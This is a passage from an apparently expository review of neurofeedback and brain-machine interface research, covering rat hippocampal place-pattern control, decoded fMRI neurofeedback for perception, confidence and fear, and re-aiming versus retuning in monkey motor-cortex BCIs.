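The patients were also told to think of the target, so the experiment shows that thinking of someone can raise the firing of a cell that responds to that person's picture. It doesn't show that people rewarded for the firing alone, with no picture or instruction, would discover the thought for themselves. The monkeys with the tone had to make that kind of discovery, which may be one reason they needed months.

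### Going to a place without walking there

In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface* (2023), Lai, Tanaka and colleagues rewarded rats for a pattern of activity associated with a place, because rats can't follow an instruction to imagine something. The hippocampus contains place cells, which fire mainly when the animal is in certain spots. These spots differ from cell to cell, so a decoder can estimate where the rat is from the activity of many cells at once.

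The rats first ran on a ball that moved them through a virtual arena to a tall marker, where they got a drink. The marker then moved somewhere else. After about 40 minutes, Lai and colleagues trained a neural network, the decoder, to estimate a rat's position from its hippocampal activity, which they recorded through 128 channels. They then disconnected the ball. In the first task, the display moved the rat toward whatever location the decoder estimated, so to reach the marker the rat had to produce activity corresponding to places it was not yet in.

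Three rats succeeded, and a fourth could not do this task or the next one. Trials took 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 6.9 seconds when the rats ran. The decoder's delay and the smoothing of the display accounted for a few of the extra seconds. The rats could run on the disconnected ball, and at first they did, but running was not necessary. They kept still in 10 of 161 trials and reached the marker in all 10.

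In the second task, the rat stayed in the centre of the arena and the decoded location moved an object. The rat got a drink for as long as the object touched the marker. Lai and colleagues identified 38 periods of at least eight seconds in which the ball did not move, the longest lasting 44 seconds. In 34 of them, the rats were moving the object to the marker or holding it there. One of the three rats could not see the object, so watching it move cannot have been essential to the task.

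A rat might have controlled the decoder's output with activity that had little to do with the decoded place. To check, Lai and colleagues compared the activity in each task with the average activity when the rat had run through the decoded location. In the first task, the two matched about as well as they did during ordinary running. In the second, the match was poorer over half a second but just as good over longer periods. The rats were therefore producing activity close to their natural patterns for those places.

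The marker was visible throughout, and the rats usually turned toward it, so seeing it may have helped them. Coulter, Gillespie and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, removed this visual cue. Their six rats explored a maze with two arms and then stayed near a port in the centre, where they could not see the ends of the arms. Whenever the decoder detected the pattern for the far end of the target arm, a tone signalled that milk was available. The target arm changed every three days.

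All six rats earned the maximum number of rewards in at least some sessions. The target pattern was about twice as common as in earlier sessions, when the rats had earned milk by turning their heads toward an arm. In 65 to 75 percent of the rewarded events, the decoded location was at the target alone or jumped straight there from the rat's position. It rarely travelled down the arm the way it would be expected to if the rats had been imagining a walk.

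For these rats, the rule came close to requiring the function, if "function" means producing the hippocampal pattern for a place. The rats may not have imagined being there, because a pattern could be accurate enough for the decoder without the rest of the brain using it as a memory. There is some indirect evidence that other areas do use such patterns. Coulter and colleagues cite work in which artificially activating the pattern for a distant place was enough to produce the behaviour associated with it. But neither group tested what the rats expected or remembered while they produced a pattern for reward.

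The pattern could also come to represent a different place. If a cell that used to fire at the end of an arm began to fire at the centre, where the rat was now getting milk, the decoder would still decode its spikes as the end of the arm. Coulter and colleagues looked for such a shift and found some evidence of it in two of the six rats. They rebuilt the decoder from new exploration at the start of every session, so it could adjust to shifts between sessions but not to any that happened while the rat was earning milk.

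### One neuron or a pattern

Many mental acts can raise the firing of one neuron, but fewer can produce a particular pattern across a population. Suppose three of a rat's place cells each fire at 4 spikes per second when it is at rest. They fire at 12, 2 and 4 when the rat thinks of the left corner, and all three fire at 12 when a noise startles it. If the reward requires the first cell to exceed 10, the rat gets it in both cases. If the first cell must exceed the average of the other two by at least 5, the rat gets the reward only when it thinks of the corner, because the difference is 9 for the thought and 0 for the startle.

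Recording more neurons isn't enough unless the decoder compares the cells with one another. If it only adds the three rates, the thought scores 18 and the startle scores 36, so the reward would favour the startle. Even when the decoder compares the cells, rates of 30, 20 and 4 would satisfy the second rule without being the pattern for the left corner, although a rat may be unable to produce them. Astrand and colleagues draw a related distinction between neurofeedback that rewards the size of a brain signal and neurofeedback that rewards the information it contains.

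Lai and colleagues tested whether general changes in firing could explain their rats' success. They randomly exchanged spikes between neurons and ran the shuffled data through the same decoder. This kept the overall amount of firing but destroyed the relation between neurons and places, and the simulated trips to the marker took much longer. The patients' task also helped rule out general excitement as an explanation, because it set one neuron's firing against another's. Schafer and Moore rewarded single neurons without such a comparison, so they needed the search test to find out what the monkeys were doing.

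A decoder that uses many cells may still depend on only a few at any moment. In the experiment by Coulter and colleagues, an average of 1.8 to 8.1 strongly contributing cells, depending on the rat, were active just before a detection. Distractions can also weaken a population readout. Astrand and colleagues describe a study that used neurons in the frontal eye field to decode which of two places a monkey was attending to. Accuracy was up to 90 percent, but performance fell by 20 percent when distracting stimuli were present.

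### A strategy or a fixed bond

Critics can object that these experiments show only how the subjects chose to earn the reward. Attending to a place or thinking of a person was an easy way to earn it, and under another rule the subjects might have found a way that didn't involve the function. Fetz and Finocchio separated a cell's firing from muscle activity by making muscle activity count against the reward, but none of these experiments made the function count against it. A comparable test in the frontal eye field would reward a monkey for raising a cell's firing while attending to the opposite side of the screen.

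One reply is that the view doesn't require a fixed link between a neuron and its function. It predicts that subjects will raise a signal by doing what the signal normally accompanies, as they do when their strategy works through the function. The rats' fast learning fits this prediction. They learned to control the display or the object well in two to nine sessions, which Lai and colleagues attribute to a decoder based on the code that rats naturally use.

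The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the view. If the function rises only because it is the easiest way to earn the reward, it may stop rising once the subject finds an easier one. The view also becomes impossible to refute if its supporters count every success through the function as evidence and dismiss every other success as a different strategy. To test it, an experimenter has to name the function in advance and measure it separately from the rewarded signal. Of these experiments, Schafer and Moore's came closest to this.

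Some evidence from the frontal eye field suggests a more direct link. Squire and colleagues describe an experiment in which Moore and Fallah stimulated sites there with currents too weak to move the eyes. The monkeys became better at detecting a small change in brightness, but only at the location to which a stronger current would have moved their eyes. The experimenters produced the activity, so the monkeys' choice of strategy can't explain the improvement. But the current may have worked partly by exciting neurons elsewhere that send fibres to the stimulated site.

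Schafer and Moore's data are evidence against a direct link between attention and the firing of a single cell. Attention was correlated with the changes in firing that the monkeys produced voluntarily, but not with spontaneous fluctuations. If extra spikes from the recorded cell had been enough to draw attention to its receptive field, a spontaneous rise in its firing should have done so too. A likely explanation is that attending changes the activity of many neurons together, while one cell can fluctuate without the others. Attention would then have improved because of whatever the monkey did to raise the cell's firing, and the cell's own spikes would have contributed very little.

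## Rewarding decoded brain patterns in people

In decoded neurofeedback, people earn money for producing a particular brain pattern without knowing what it represents, whereas the patients who controlled their own neurons knew which picture to think of. The experimenters record the pattern with a scanner, so healthy volunteers can take part. Afterwards they test whether the volunteers' perception, confidence or fear has changed. This measures the function separately from the rewarded signal, which few of the experiments on single neurons did.

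### From a scan to a payment

The scanner uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each typically containing hundreds of thousands of neurons, and gives one number per voxel. The signal is also slow, typically beginning about a second after the neural activity and taking about six seconds to peak, according to *Mechanisms of brain self-regulation* (Sitaram, Sanchez-Corzo and colleagues, 2024).

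Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, developed the method with ten volunteers. They first scanned each person's brain while the person looked at striped patches tilted at 10, 70 or 130 degrees. Using activity in V1 and V2, the first areas of the cortex to process what the eyes see, they trained a classifier to tell the three orientations apart. The classifier gives each orientation a score, a weighted sum of voxel activity like the output of a linear decoder, and turns the scores into probabilities:

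pₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃))

The score sₖ measures how well the activity fits orientation k, and pₖ is the probability the classifier assigns to that orientation. Training discarded voxels that added little and kept an average of 239 per person.

The probability depends on all three scores. If the target orientation scores 1 and the others score 0, its probability is 58 percent. If the target's score stays at 1 and the others fall to −1, its probability rises to 79 percent. A person can therefore earn more by producing activity that looks less like the other orientations, even if it looks no more like the target.

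In the next stage, the volunteers lay in the scanner with no striped patch in view. The experimenters asked them to "somehow regulate" activity in the back of the brain to make a green disc as large as possible. The disc appeared six seconds later, and its size showed the probability of one orientation, which the experimenters had picked at random for each person. The volunteers knew that larger discs earned a larger bonus, but not what the size measured.

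Sitaram and colleagues place the method between two kinds of neurofeedback. In one, people know which signal they are trying to control. In the other, they don't know that their brain activity affects anything, as when it changes the difficulty of a video game.

### Better vision for one orientation

Four of the ten volunteers trained for five days and the other six for ten days, with up to 180 attempts a day. The target's probability was near chance in the first 30 attempts but rose above chance before the end of the first day.

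Before and after the training, the volunteers had to identify the orientation of patches partly obscured by visual noise. They became better at recognizing the target orientation but not the other two, and the gain was significant at one of the four noise levels. People who had produced more of the target pattern also improved more. The correlation was 0.87 for the total over all attempts, but this total is naturally larger for people who trained for ten days. The correlation was still 0.74 for the average per attempt, which doesn't automatically grow with more training.

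Six other people took the two vision tests without any neurofeedback and did not improve. This suggests that practice on the tests didn't cause the trained group's improvement, but these six did not spend days in a scanner trying to enlarge a disc. The two untrained orientations are a better control, because effort or a belief in the training should have helped with all three orientations.

### A colour for vertical stripes

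In a related experiment, *Learning to Associate Orientation with Color in Early Visual Areas* (2016), Amano, Shibata and colleagues tested whether a rewarded pattern could become associated with something the person was looking at. The researchers trained classifiers to distinguish red stripes from green ones using activity in V1 and V2, with about 70 percent accuracy. For three days, 12 people then looked at grey vertical stripes and earned larger discs when their activity resembled the pattern for red. None of them reported thinking of red.

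After the training, participants judged whether faintly tinted stripes were red or green. They called a neutral grey "red" more often than chance when the stripes were vertical. Six untrained people showed no significant effect of orientation. Sitaram and colleagues write that changes in behaviour after neurofeedback typically fade, but this effect was still present three to five months later.

As a side effect of the training, people also tended to see horizontal stripes as slightly green, although they had seen no horizontal stripes during it. Amano and colleagues point out that the classifier compared red with green, so the reward favoured a state that was "more likely to be red, not green" and may have changed how strongly cells for the two colours inhibit each other. If so, the volunteers learned the contrast that the classifier measured, which differs slightly from the "red" the experimenters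 intended.

### Confidence without accuracy

People are usually more confident when they are right, so a brain pattern that accompanies confidence will often accompany accuracy too. Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, used decoded neurofeedback to separate confidence from accuracy. Participants watched moving dots, judged whether they were going left or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The experimenters trained classifiers to distinguish high from low confidence from activity in several frontal and parietal areas.

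Ten people were then rewarded for the high-confidence pattern on two days and for the low-confidence pattern on another two days, at least a week apart. Half of them started with the high-confidence pattern. Confidence rose in nine of the ten after high-confidence training and fell in seven of the ten after low-confidence training. If the changes were random, they would match the training this often only about 0.6 percent of the time. The accuracy of people's judgements did not change.

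The experimenters estimated that upward training in the first week raised confidence ratings by 0.37 points, or about 20 percent, and that downward training had about a third of that effect. The evidence that training can lower confidence is therefore weaker than the evidence that it can raise it. Training in the second week had about a fifth of the effect of training in the first.

The training may also have changed how people used the rating scale, not how confident they were. Cortese and colleagues argue that a new habit of giving high ratings should have raised ratings for right and wrong answers alike, but ratings rose mainly for wrong answers. After upward training, the ratings also became worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This argument has some force, but the difference in how much ratings rose for right and wrong answers wasn't statistically significant, and ratings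 of right answers may have had less room to rise. The researchers concede that the question is hard to settle, because confidence is usually measured by people's own reports. They suggest testing whether people who have become less confident in what they see also rely on it less when they combine it with other information.

Researchers have also used the method to change preferences. *Neurofeedback*, a review of the technique's potential for abuse, describes an experiment that trained some people to like faces they had first rated as neutral, and others to dislike them. Their ratings moved in the intended direction for the faces used in training but not for other faces. *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments* reports that both groups trained with patterns in the cingulate cortex. A general increase in activity there could hardly have produced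 both effects.

### Paying people for the pattern of something they fear

Fear provides a direct test of whether producing a brain signal also engages its function. If it does, people who produce the brain pattern for something frightening should feel or show some fear.

Koizumi, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity*, gave 17 people uncomfortable shocks along with red and green stripes until both colours made them sweat slightly, measured as a change in skin conductance. For the next three days, they looked at grey stripes and earned money when activity in V1 and V2 matched the pattern for one of the two colours. The average decoded probability of that colour was 50 percent (chance) on the first day, then 59 and 57 percent on the next two.

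The participants didn't report any fear during the training. Their skin responses were weaker than they had been to the coloured stripes, and were no stronger on attempts where the classifier detected the feared colour. The classifier's probabilities for that colour were low on average, but they varied so widely between attempts, with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points, that they must often have been close to 100%. The pattern's faintness therefore probably doesn't explain why the training didn't seem to frighten the participants.

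The experimenters then revived the fear with four shocks and showed the coloured stripes again. Skin responses were weaker to the colour whose pattern had earned money than to the other colour. The amygdala, a region important for reacting to threats, also responded less to that colour. Koizumi and colleagues had expected this because pairing a feared thing with a reward is an established way to reduce fear. The rewarded pattern must have kept some connection to its colour, because the change was specific to that colour. But the pattern did not evoke the fear that the colour itself did.

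Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, extended the test to animals that people already feared, such as snakes and spiders. Training a classifier would normally require frightened people to look at dozens of pictures of the animal, so the experimenters used other people's scans instead. They compared how different brains responded to 39 other categories of animals and objects, worked out how to convert one person's patterns into another's, and then converted the other people's patterns for the feared animal into the frightened person's. Classifiers trained on the converted patterns were correct 82 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for classifiers trained on a person's own scans, because they could draw on data from 29 people.

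Seventeen people, each with a strong fear of at least two kinds of animal, trained for five days. A computer chose one animal as the target and another as the control, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. Afterwards, responses to the target animal had fallen by 0.62 standard deviations in the amygdala and 0.55 in the skin, both medium-sized effects. Responses to the control animal did not change significantly.

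### What the scanner cannot see

These results show that the rewarded patterns had specific effects, but not that the neurons fired as they did when people saw the stripes or animals. Suppose one voxel contains 60 cells that prefer vertical lines and 40 that prefer horizontal ones, and a second voxel contains 40 and 60. When the person sees a vertical line, the vertical cells fire at 10 spikes per second and the horizontal cells are silent. If the scanner added up the firing, it would record 600 from the first voxel and 400 from the second. It would record the same numbers if every cell in the first voxel fired at 6 and every cell in the second at 4. The classifier would detect a vertical line in both cases, although in the second case the cells that prefer vertical lines are no more active than the other cells in the same voxel. Attending to a part of the screen that the first voxel responds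 to might produce this second pattern of firing.

Huang raised this objection to the orientation experiment in *Hebbian Plasticity for Improving Perceptual Decisions* (2016), along with another about the speed of learning. If each of 239 voxels can go up or down, there are 2²³⁹ possible patterns, far too many to search in a hundred attempts. Shibata, Sasaki and colleagues reply in *Response to Comment on “Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback”* that the voxels don't vary independently. The ten combinations of voxels that varied most accounted for 60 percent of the variation during the training, compared with only about 4 percent if the voxels were independent. The ten main combinations from scans of people viewing stripes accounted for more than 40 percent of the variation during the training, and this share grew over the days.

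This answers the objection about speed well, and it resembles the finding that monkeys learn fastest when they can use patterns they already produce. Another, simpler answer is that the volunteers did not have to find one exact combination, since any pattern with a high enough probability made the disc large. But this strengthens the other objection, because the more patterns earn the reward, the less certain we can be that people were producing the original one.

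The analysis of variation does little to resolve that doubt, because the combinations that vary most need not be the ones that represent orientation. For the one person whose results the reply shows in detail, orientation was clearest in the third, ninth and tenth combinations. That person's patterns on the fifth day of training closely resembled those that the target stripes evoked. But the resemblance is between voxel patterns, so it can't distinguish the two ways of firing in the example above.

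Shibata and colleagues also argue that the volunteers' improved vision shows that the training affected neurons. It surely did, since perception could hardly improve otherwise. The improvement was specific to the target orientation, so the rewarded activity probably had something to do with orientation. But a mixture of activity related and unrelated to orientation could have had the same result, so the improvement doesn't show how closely the neurons reproduced their response to real stripes.

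### Did people know what they were doing?

A person who imagined tilted lines could have enlarged the disc and practised seeing that orientation at the same time. This would be ordinary re-aiming, with imagery in place of an intended movement. To test for this, experimenters usually ask people after the training to guess their target.

The guesses have been close to chance. In the orientation experiment, people chose their target no more often than the other two orientations. In the confidence experiment, five people correctly guessed which training they had received first, and four guessed wrong. In the two fear experiments, people were right 62.5 and 47 percent of the time, where chance was 50 percent.

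With so few people, each test could have missed a good deal of awareness. When ten people choose among three options, at least seven must be right for the result to differ significantly from chance. If half of them knew the answer and the rest guessed, just under seven would be right on average. The agreement among the experiments is more convincing than any single result.

In a later trial with people who had phobias, the experimenters asked about strategies after every session, and nobody reported thinking of the target animal. Participants said they had thought about family and friends, imagined playing sports, done mental arithmetic or focused on their breath. A strategy that seemed to work at one moment did not seem to work later. These reports are hard to reconcile with deliberate imagery, and fit better with a process in which the brain repeats patterns that happened to precede a large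 disc.

### Looking for the pattern in other areas

Imagery and attention involve many parts of the brain, so if either had produced the rewarded pattern, activity elsewhere should have risen and fallen with the classifier's output from one attempt to the next. Shibata and colleagues checked several other visual areas, along with parietal and prefrontal areas, and found that activity in each accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation in the output. The same areas had carried information about orientation when people looked at real stripes. Amano and colleagues likewise found that V4, an area involved in colour vision, carried information about colour when people saw coloured stripes but very little during training.

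The comparison is less clear than it appears. When a person looks at stripes, the image drives all these areas strongly. Without an image the signal is weaker, so noise in the V1 and V2 scans makes up more of the classifier's output, and activity in other areas cannot predict that noise. An area could also start the process without containing a readable pattern. In *Neuroscience*, a commentary on the colour experiment, deBettencourt and Norman (2016) note that the dense connections between brain regions make it hard to isolate what one region contributes to learning. Amano and colleagues accept that they could not completely exclude contributions from other areas.

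Activity evoked by a real spider spreads from the visual areas to regions such as the amygdala. Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues found that activity in those regions was much less related to the classifier's output during the training than when people looked at the animals. This counts against hidden imagery, but it also suggests that the rewarded pattern stayed local and so lost some of its usual effects on the rest of the brain. The researchers think this disconnection may be important for reducing fear.

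### Simulating the training

In a simulation, the experimenters know what produced the signal. *Self-regulation strategy, feedback timing and hemodynamic properties modulate learning* describes a model of V1 with 1,000 voxels. Each of eight orientations had 25 voxels tuned to it, and the other 800 had no preference. All the voxels had spontaneous activity, and a filter delayed and smoothed their output as blood flow does. Some simulations used a classifier for 10, 70 and 130 degrees, the angles used in the orientation experiment.

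Such a model can show whether simple trial and error could work despite the delay. Sitaram and colleagues report that in simulations, automatic learning from reward did better with intermittent feedback, such as a disc shown at the end of each attempt, while deliberate strategies did better with continuous feedback. This makes it more plausible that people could learn without a conscious strategy. But the model's smallest unit is the voxel, so the model can't show which neurons inside a voxel would change. *The DecNef collection*, which combines data from more than 60 people in five experiments, describes reinforcement learning as a plausible mechanism but says the neural mechanism is still elusive.

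### Expectation, effort and muscles

In neurofeedback generally, people may benefit for reasons unrelated to the signal, such as expecting to improve, concentrating for hours, or getting better at a test by repeating it. They may also control the signal in unintended ways. Scalp electrodes pick up electrical activity from forehead and jaw muscles, so someone may be able to earn a reward by tensing or relaxing the face. In a scanner, head movements and changes in breathing can affect the measurements.

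Decoded neurofeedback is partly protected against these problems. The classifiers for orientation had roughly balanced positive and negative weights, so a change that affects all voxels equally, as a deep breath might, would mostly cancel out, though a change that affects some voxels more than others would not. People who don't know their target also have no reason to expect more improvement for it than for the control.

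Other kinds of neurofeedback often need a sham group, whose members see feedback that doesn't depend on their own brain activity. *Neurofeedback of slow cortical potentials* describes an experiment in which 20 healthy adults trained for 16 sessions to control slow voltage shifts in the EEG. Nine received real feedback and eleven received sham. Halfway through, a slow brain response during an attention test had grown more in the group with real feedback, but by the end it had returned to its original level. Scores on the test rose steadily and by similar amounts in both groups.

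The real feedback therefore seems to have affected brain activity for a time, but there is no sign that it improved attention. Practice, expectation or effort could explain the higher scores, since both groups had all three. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Without the sham group, the experimenters would have seen brain activity change and attention improve, and might easily have concluded that one had caused the other.

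### From the signal to the symptom

*A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (Cushing, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the method reduces fear in people with diagnosed phobias. Each participant had phobias of at least two animals, one of which served as the control. The experimenters built the classifiers using only data from 22 people without phobias, so the participants did not have to look at the animals they feared for this step. The experimenters randomly assigned 23 people to one, three or five days of training. They had planned for 30 but fell short because of the pandemic, and they could analyse the main result for only 18.

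The participants produced the target pattern, and the amygdala's response to the target animal fell by more than its response to the control animal (p = 0.033). On the experimenters' scale, the response fell by 0.60 for the target animal and by about 0.43 for the control animal, so most of the fall was not specific to the target. After the training, the two responses were about equal. The shared decrease may have come from getting used to the pictures or from expecting a treatment to work. The target animal had also evoked a slightly stronger response at the start, so part of its larger fall could be due to chance. The result agrees with the earlier fear experiments but adds only modest support.

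The participants said they were as afraid of the pictures as before, which Cushing and colleagues had predicted from their earlier work. The pictures had not produced a measurable skin response even before the training, so the experimenters could not test for a change in it. They also had no separate placebo group, did not follow up with the participants, and did not test whether they would approach a real animal. Mitsuo Kawato, an inventor on patents for the method, co-authored this trial and the earlier experiments on orientation, colour, confidence and fear, so replications by independent groups would be especially valuable.

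A neurofeedback treatment can fail for several reasons, which have different implications for how reward affects a signal. Sitaram and colleagues report that many people never learn to control the signal, and their lack of improvement is not evidence about whether the signal would have kept its function. If people do learn, the signal may rise without the function it used to accompany, which would be evidence that reward had separated the two. Or the function may change as intended while the illness persists because it has another cause.

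Experimenters have to measure the signal, the function and the symptoms separately to tell these apart. In the phobia trial, reported fear may have stayed the same because, according to some theories of emotion, felt fear depends on processes other than the amygdala's response. Cushing and colleagues also suggest that pictures of animals may have been too mild a test, since the participants had not rated them as very frightening at the start.

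## Telling a change of aim from a change of tuning

Retuning, a change in how a neuron's firing relates to the intended movement, can look the same as re-aiming when an experimenter plots the firing against the target. A monkey can't report what it intended, so the experimenter has to infer the aim.

### One set of firing rates, two explanations

Neurons 1 and 2 from the earlier decoder example prefer rightward (0 degrees) and upward (90 degrees) movement. This example adds neuron 3, which prefers leftward movement (180 degrees), and neuron 4, which prefers downward movement (270 degrees). All four neurons have a baseline of 20 spikes per second and a modulation of 10. Each pushes the cursor in its preferred direction when it fires above baseline and in the opposite direction when it fires below.

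The experimenter now rotates the decoder's whole output by 30 degrees counterclockwise. The monkey can compensate by aiming 30 degrees clockwise of every target. When the target is at angle t, a neuron with preferred direction p then fires at

20 + 10 cos((t − 30°) − p) = 20 + 10 cos(t − (p + 30°))

The left side describes a monkey that has changed its aim and a neuron that hasn't changed, while the right side describes a monkey that aims straight at the target and a neuron whose preferred direction has turned by 30 degrees. The firing rates are identical for every target, so no amount of recording from these neurons can distinguish the two cases. In a plot of firing rate against target direction, the upward cell's preferred direction moves from 90 to 120 degrees, and those of the other three cells shift by the same amount.

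Experimenters can better tell a change of aim from a change of tuning by changing the decoder for only some of the neurons. Suppose they rotate the directions in which neurons 1 and 2 push the cursor by 60 degrees counterclockwise and leave neurons 3 and 4 alone. If the monkey aims straight at a target, neurons 3 and 4 push the cursor toward the target and neurons 1 and 2 push the cursor 60 degrees off course, so it moves 30 degrees off course. The table gives each neuron's preferred direction in degrees, with its activity plotted against target direction, after each of three ways of correcting this error.

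| Neuron | Before | New decoder direction | Re-aiming only | Retuning only | Some of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 0 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 (up) | 90 | 150 | 120 | 150 | 130 |
| 3 (left) | 180 | 180 | 210 | 180 | 200 |
| 4 (down) | 270 | 270 | 300 | 270 | 290 |

With re-aiming only, the monkey aims 30 degrees clockwise of each target and all four neurons shift by 30 degrees. With retuning only, the monkey aims at the target, and neurons 1 and 2 take on their new decoder directions. In the last column, the monkey aims 20 degrees clockwise and neurons 1 and 2 also retune by 20 degrees. Neurons 3 and 4 shift by 20 degrees, which reveals the change of aim. Neurons 1 and 2 shift by 40 degrees, and the extra 20 degrees comes from retuning.

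Re-aiming corrects the cursor's direction, but the two pairs of neurons still push it in directions 60 degrees apart, so it moves at only 87 percent of its old speed. Retuning restores the full speed. The monkey could also reduce the modulation of neurons 1 and 2, so that they contribute less to the movement. If those two neurons stopped responding to the monkey's aim altogether, neurons 3 and 4 would move the cursor straight to the target at half its old speed.

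The comparison assumes that neurons 3 and 4 have kept their tuning. If every neuron had retuned by the same amount, the result would look like a change of aim.

### Changing the decoder for some of the neurons

Jarosiewicz, Chase and colleagues (2008) used this design with three monkeys in *Functional network reorganization during learning in a brain-computer interface paradigm*. With both arms restrained, each monkey used the activity of an average of about 40 motor cortex units to move a cursor from the centre of a virtual cube to one of its corners. The experimenters then picked a quarter or half of the units at random and turned their decoder directions by 90 degrees about a common axis.

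The researchers estimated tuning from the firing in the 200 milliseconds before the cursor was halfway to the target, hoping to capture the monkey's aim before it had time to correct an error it could see. When they reassigned a quarter of the units, preferred directions shifted by 6.4 degrees on average, and the reassigned units shifted 4.6 degrees more than the others. When they reassigned half, the average shift was 18.9 degrees and the difference was 5.6 degrees. The monkeys therefore seem to have changed their aim and also retuned the reassigned units slightly, though by far less than the 90-degree turn in the decoder. The modulation of the reassigned units also fell by 0.84 spikes per second, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.19 in the others.

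The timing of the correction is further evidence of re-aiming. Just after the decoder changed, the units that had kept their decoder directions began to counteract the error only after about 400 milliseconds, presumably once the monkey saw the cursor going off course. After practice, they counteracted it from the start of the movement, so the monkey was already planning to aim elsewhere.

Jarosiewicz and colleagues had difficulty determining exactly how much each change contributed. Chase, Kass and Schwartz (2012), in *Behavioral and neural correlates of visuomotor adaptation observed through a brain-computer interface*, estimated these contributions from 124 experiments with two monkeys, 107 of them with the same animal. The cursor now moved in two dimensions, with 16 targets, and a typical experiment used 26 units. In many experiments the cursor was invisible for roughly the first half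 of its path, so the monkey could not correct that part by sight.

Chase and colleagues estimated the aim and the tuning in alternation. They first assumed that the monkey aimed at the targets and fitted a tuning curve to each unit. They then used these curves to find the aim for each target that made the recorded spikes most likely, refitted the curves to the new aims, and repeated both steps until the curves settled. The method could not distinguish a rotation of every aim from an opposite rotation of every preferred direction, so they assumed that the average rotation of preferred directions was zero among the units they had not reassigned.

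They could then calculate where the cursor would have gone if only the aims had changed, or only the tuning. In one experiment, the altered decoder would have caused an average error of 25.7 degrees if the monkey had not adapted. The new tuning alone would have reduced this to 22.2 degrees, and the new aims alone to 4.2. With both, the error was 0.7 degrees. Across all the experiments, re-aiming accounted for about 85 percent of the correction and changes in the tuning of particular units for about 15 percent (the paper gives 86 and 14 in its summary, and 84 and 16 in its results). These are shares of the error that the monkeys corrected, and about 40 percent of the expected error remained even after some 300 successful attempts.

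The 15 percent includes both turned preferred directions and reduced modulation, and neither paper gives a separate figure for reduced modulation. The reassigned units seem to have lost more modulation than the others only when the experimenters reassigned few units. When they reassigned a quarter, modulation fell by 1.4 spikes per second in those units and 0.4 in the others. When they reassigned half, it fell by 1.1 in the reassigned units and 1.2 in the others. Chase and colleagues found the same pattern in the 2008 recordings. One reason may be that a monkey can make less use of a quarter of its units and still control the cursor well, whereas losing half of them would slow the cursor a good deal.

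Some of the 15 percent may be re-aiming that went undetected because the analysis included only the direction of the intended movement. For example, several upward cells might also respond to grip force, and most of them might by chance be among the reassigned units. A monkey that imagined gripping harder for some targets could then change the firing of these cells without changing the others much. This would look like retuning in the analysis, although each cell had kept its relation to direction and grip. The re-aiming theory, in which an animal can adjust more command variables than direction and speed, predicts effects of this kind.

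The 85 percent could likewise include retuning that affected every unit equally. Chase and colleagues think a change in the input to the motor cortex is more likely. They cite experiments in which people given magnetic stimulation of this area still learned to correct their movements but retained less of what they had learned. They also acknowledge that models in which only synapses change can reproduce both the shared shift and the extra shift. The split between the two shifts is well supported, but matching each to a mechanism requires further assumptions.

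### Four neurons with arbitrary directions

Liu and Schieber gave their monkeys a decoder that they could rarely master by rotating their aim. Each of the four rewarded units pushed the cursor right, left, up or down, and Liu and Schieber assigned each unit's direction at random, regardless of its tuning. The task was so hard that they had to let the monkey move the cursor through wrong targets on the way to the right one, and hold it there for only 50 milliseconds, compared with 600 when the monkey used a joystick. The monkeys learned eight such assignments between them, and the recordings came 7 to 17 days after training on each began.

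Twenty-six of the rewarded units had clear tuning with both the joystick and the BCI. All but one changed preferred direction between the two tasks, and on average they moved closer to their assigned directions. In five of the eight assignments, some rewarded units turned clockwise and others counterclockwise, and Liu and Schieber concluded that re-aiming was unlikely. Among the unrewarded units with clear tuning in both tasks, 72 percent in one monkey and 74 percent in the other also changed preferred direction significantly. These units came from six areas of the cortex, and in seven of the eight assignments they showed no overall rotation.

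This is good evidence that the monkeys did not rotate all their aims by the same angle. It is weaker evidence against re-aiming in general, because a monkey can also choose a different offset for each target, as Hwang and colleagues' monkey did. Suppose the four cells from the table have a new decoder in which the rightward cell pushes up, the upward cell pushes right, the leftward cell pushes down and the downward cell pushes left. The monkey can send the cursor straight to every target by aiming at 90 − t when the target is at angle t, so it aims up for a target on the right and right for a target at the top.

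When firing is plotted against target direction, the rightward cell appears to prefer up, the upward cell appears to prefer right, and the other two appear to have moved exactly to their assigned directions. Two of the four shifts are 90 degrees clockwise and two are 90 degrees counterclockwise. An unrewarded cell with preferred direction p appears to prefer 90 − p, so different cells shift by different amounts, and the shifts cancel out if the cells' preferred directions are evenly spread. This matches the main features of Liu and Schieber's results without any neuron changing its tuning.

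Few random assignments would have such a tidy solution. But the relaxed rules allowed imperfect ones, and the cursor's path was about 55 percent longer than with the joystick in one monkey and 70 percent longer in the other. The unrewarded units could help show whether the monkeys changed their aim or the neurons changed their tuning. One could find the set of aims that best explains the unrewarded units' firing, assuming those units kept their joystick tuning, and then test whether the same aims predict the rewarded units' firing. A consistent difference between the predicted and recorded firing would be better evidence of retuning than shifts in opposite directions.

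Some of the shifts Liu and Schieber found may also have come from restraining the monkey's arm rather than from learning the decoder. They compared joystick control, in which the monkey moved its arm, with BCI control, in which the arm was restrained. Jarosiewicz and colleagues compared two periods of BCI control, both with the arms restrained.

### Why the decoder matters

The design of the decoder could explain much of the disagreement between these experiments. Jarosiewicz and Chase turned all the reassigned units by the same angle, so one change of aim could correct most of the error. In the four-neuron example, the cursor is only 13 percent slower after the monkey re-aims, and a monkey with two seconds to reach the target has little reason to improve on that. An arbitrary assignment may leave much larger errors even after the monkey has found its best aims, so the monkey would have more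 to gain from retuning.

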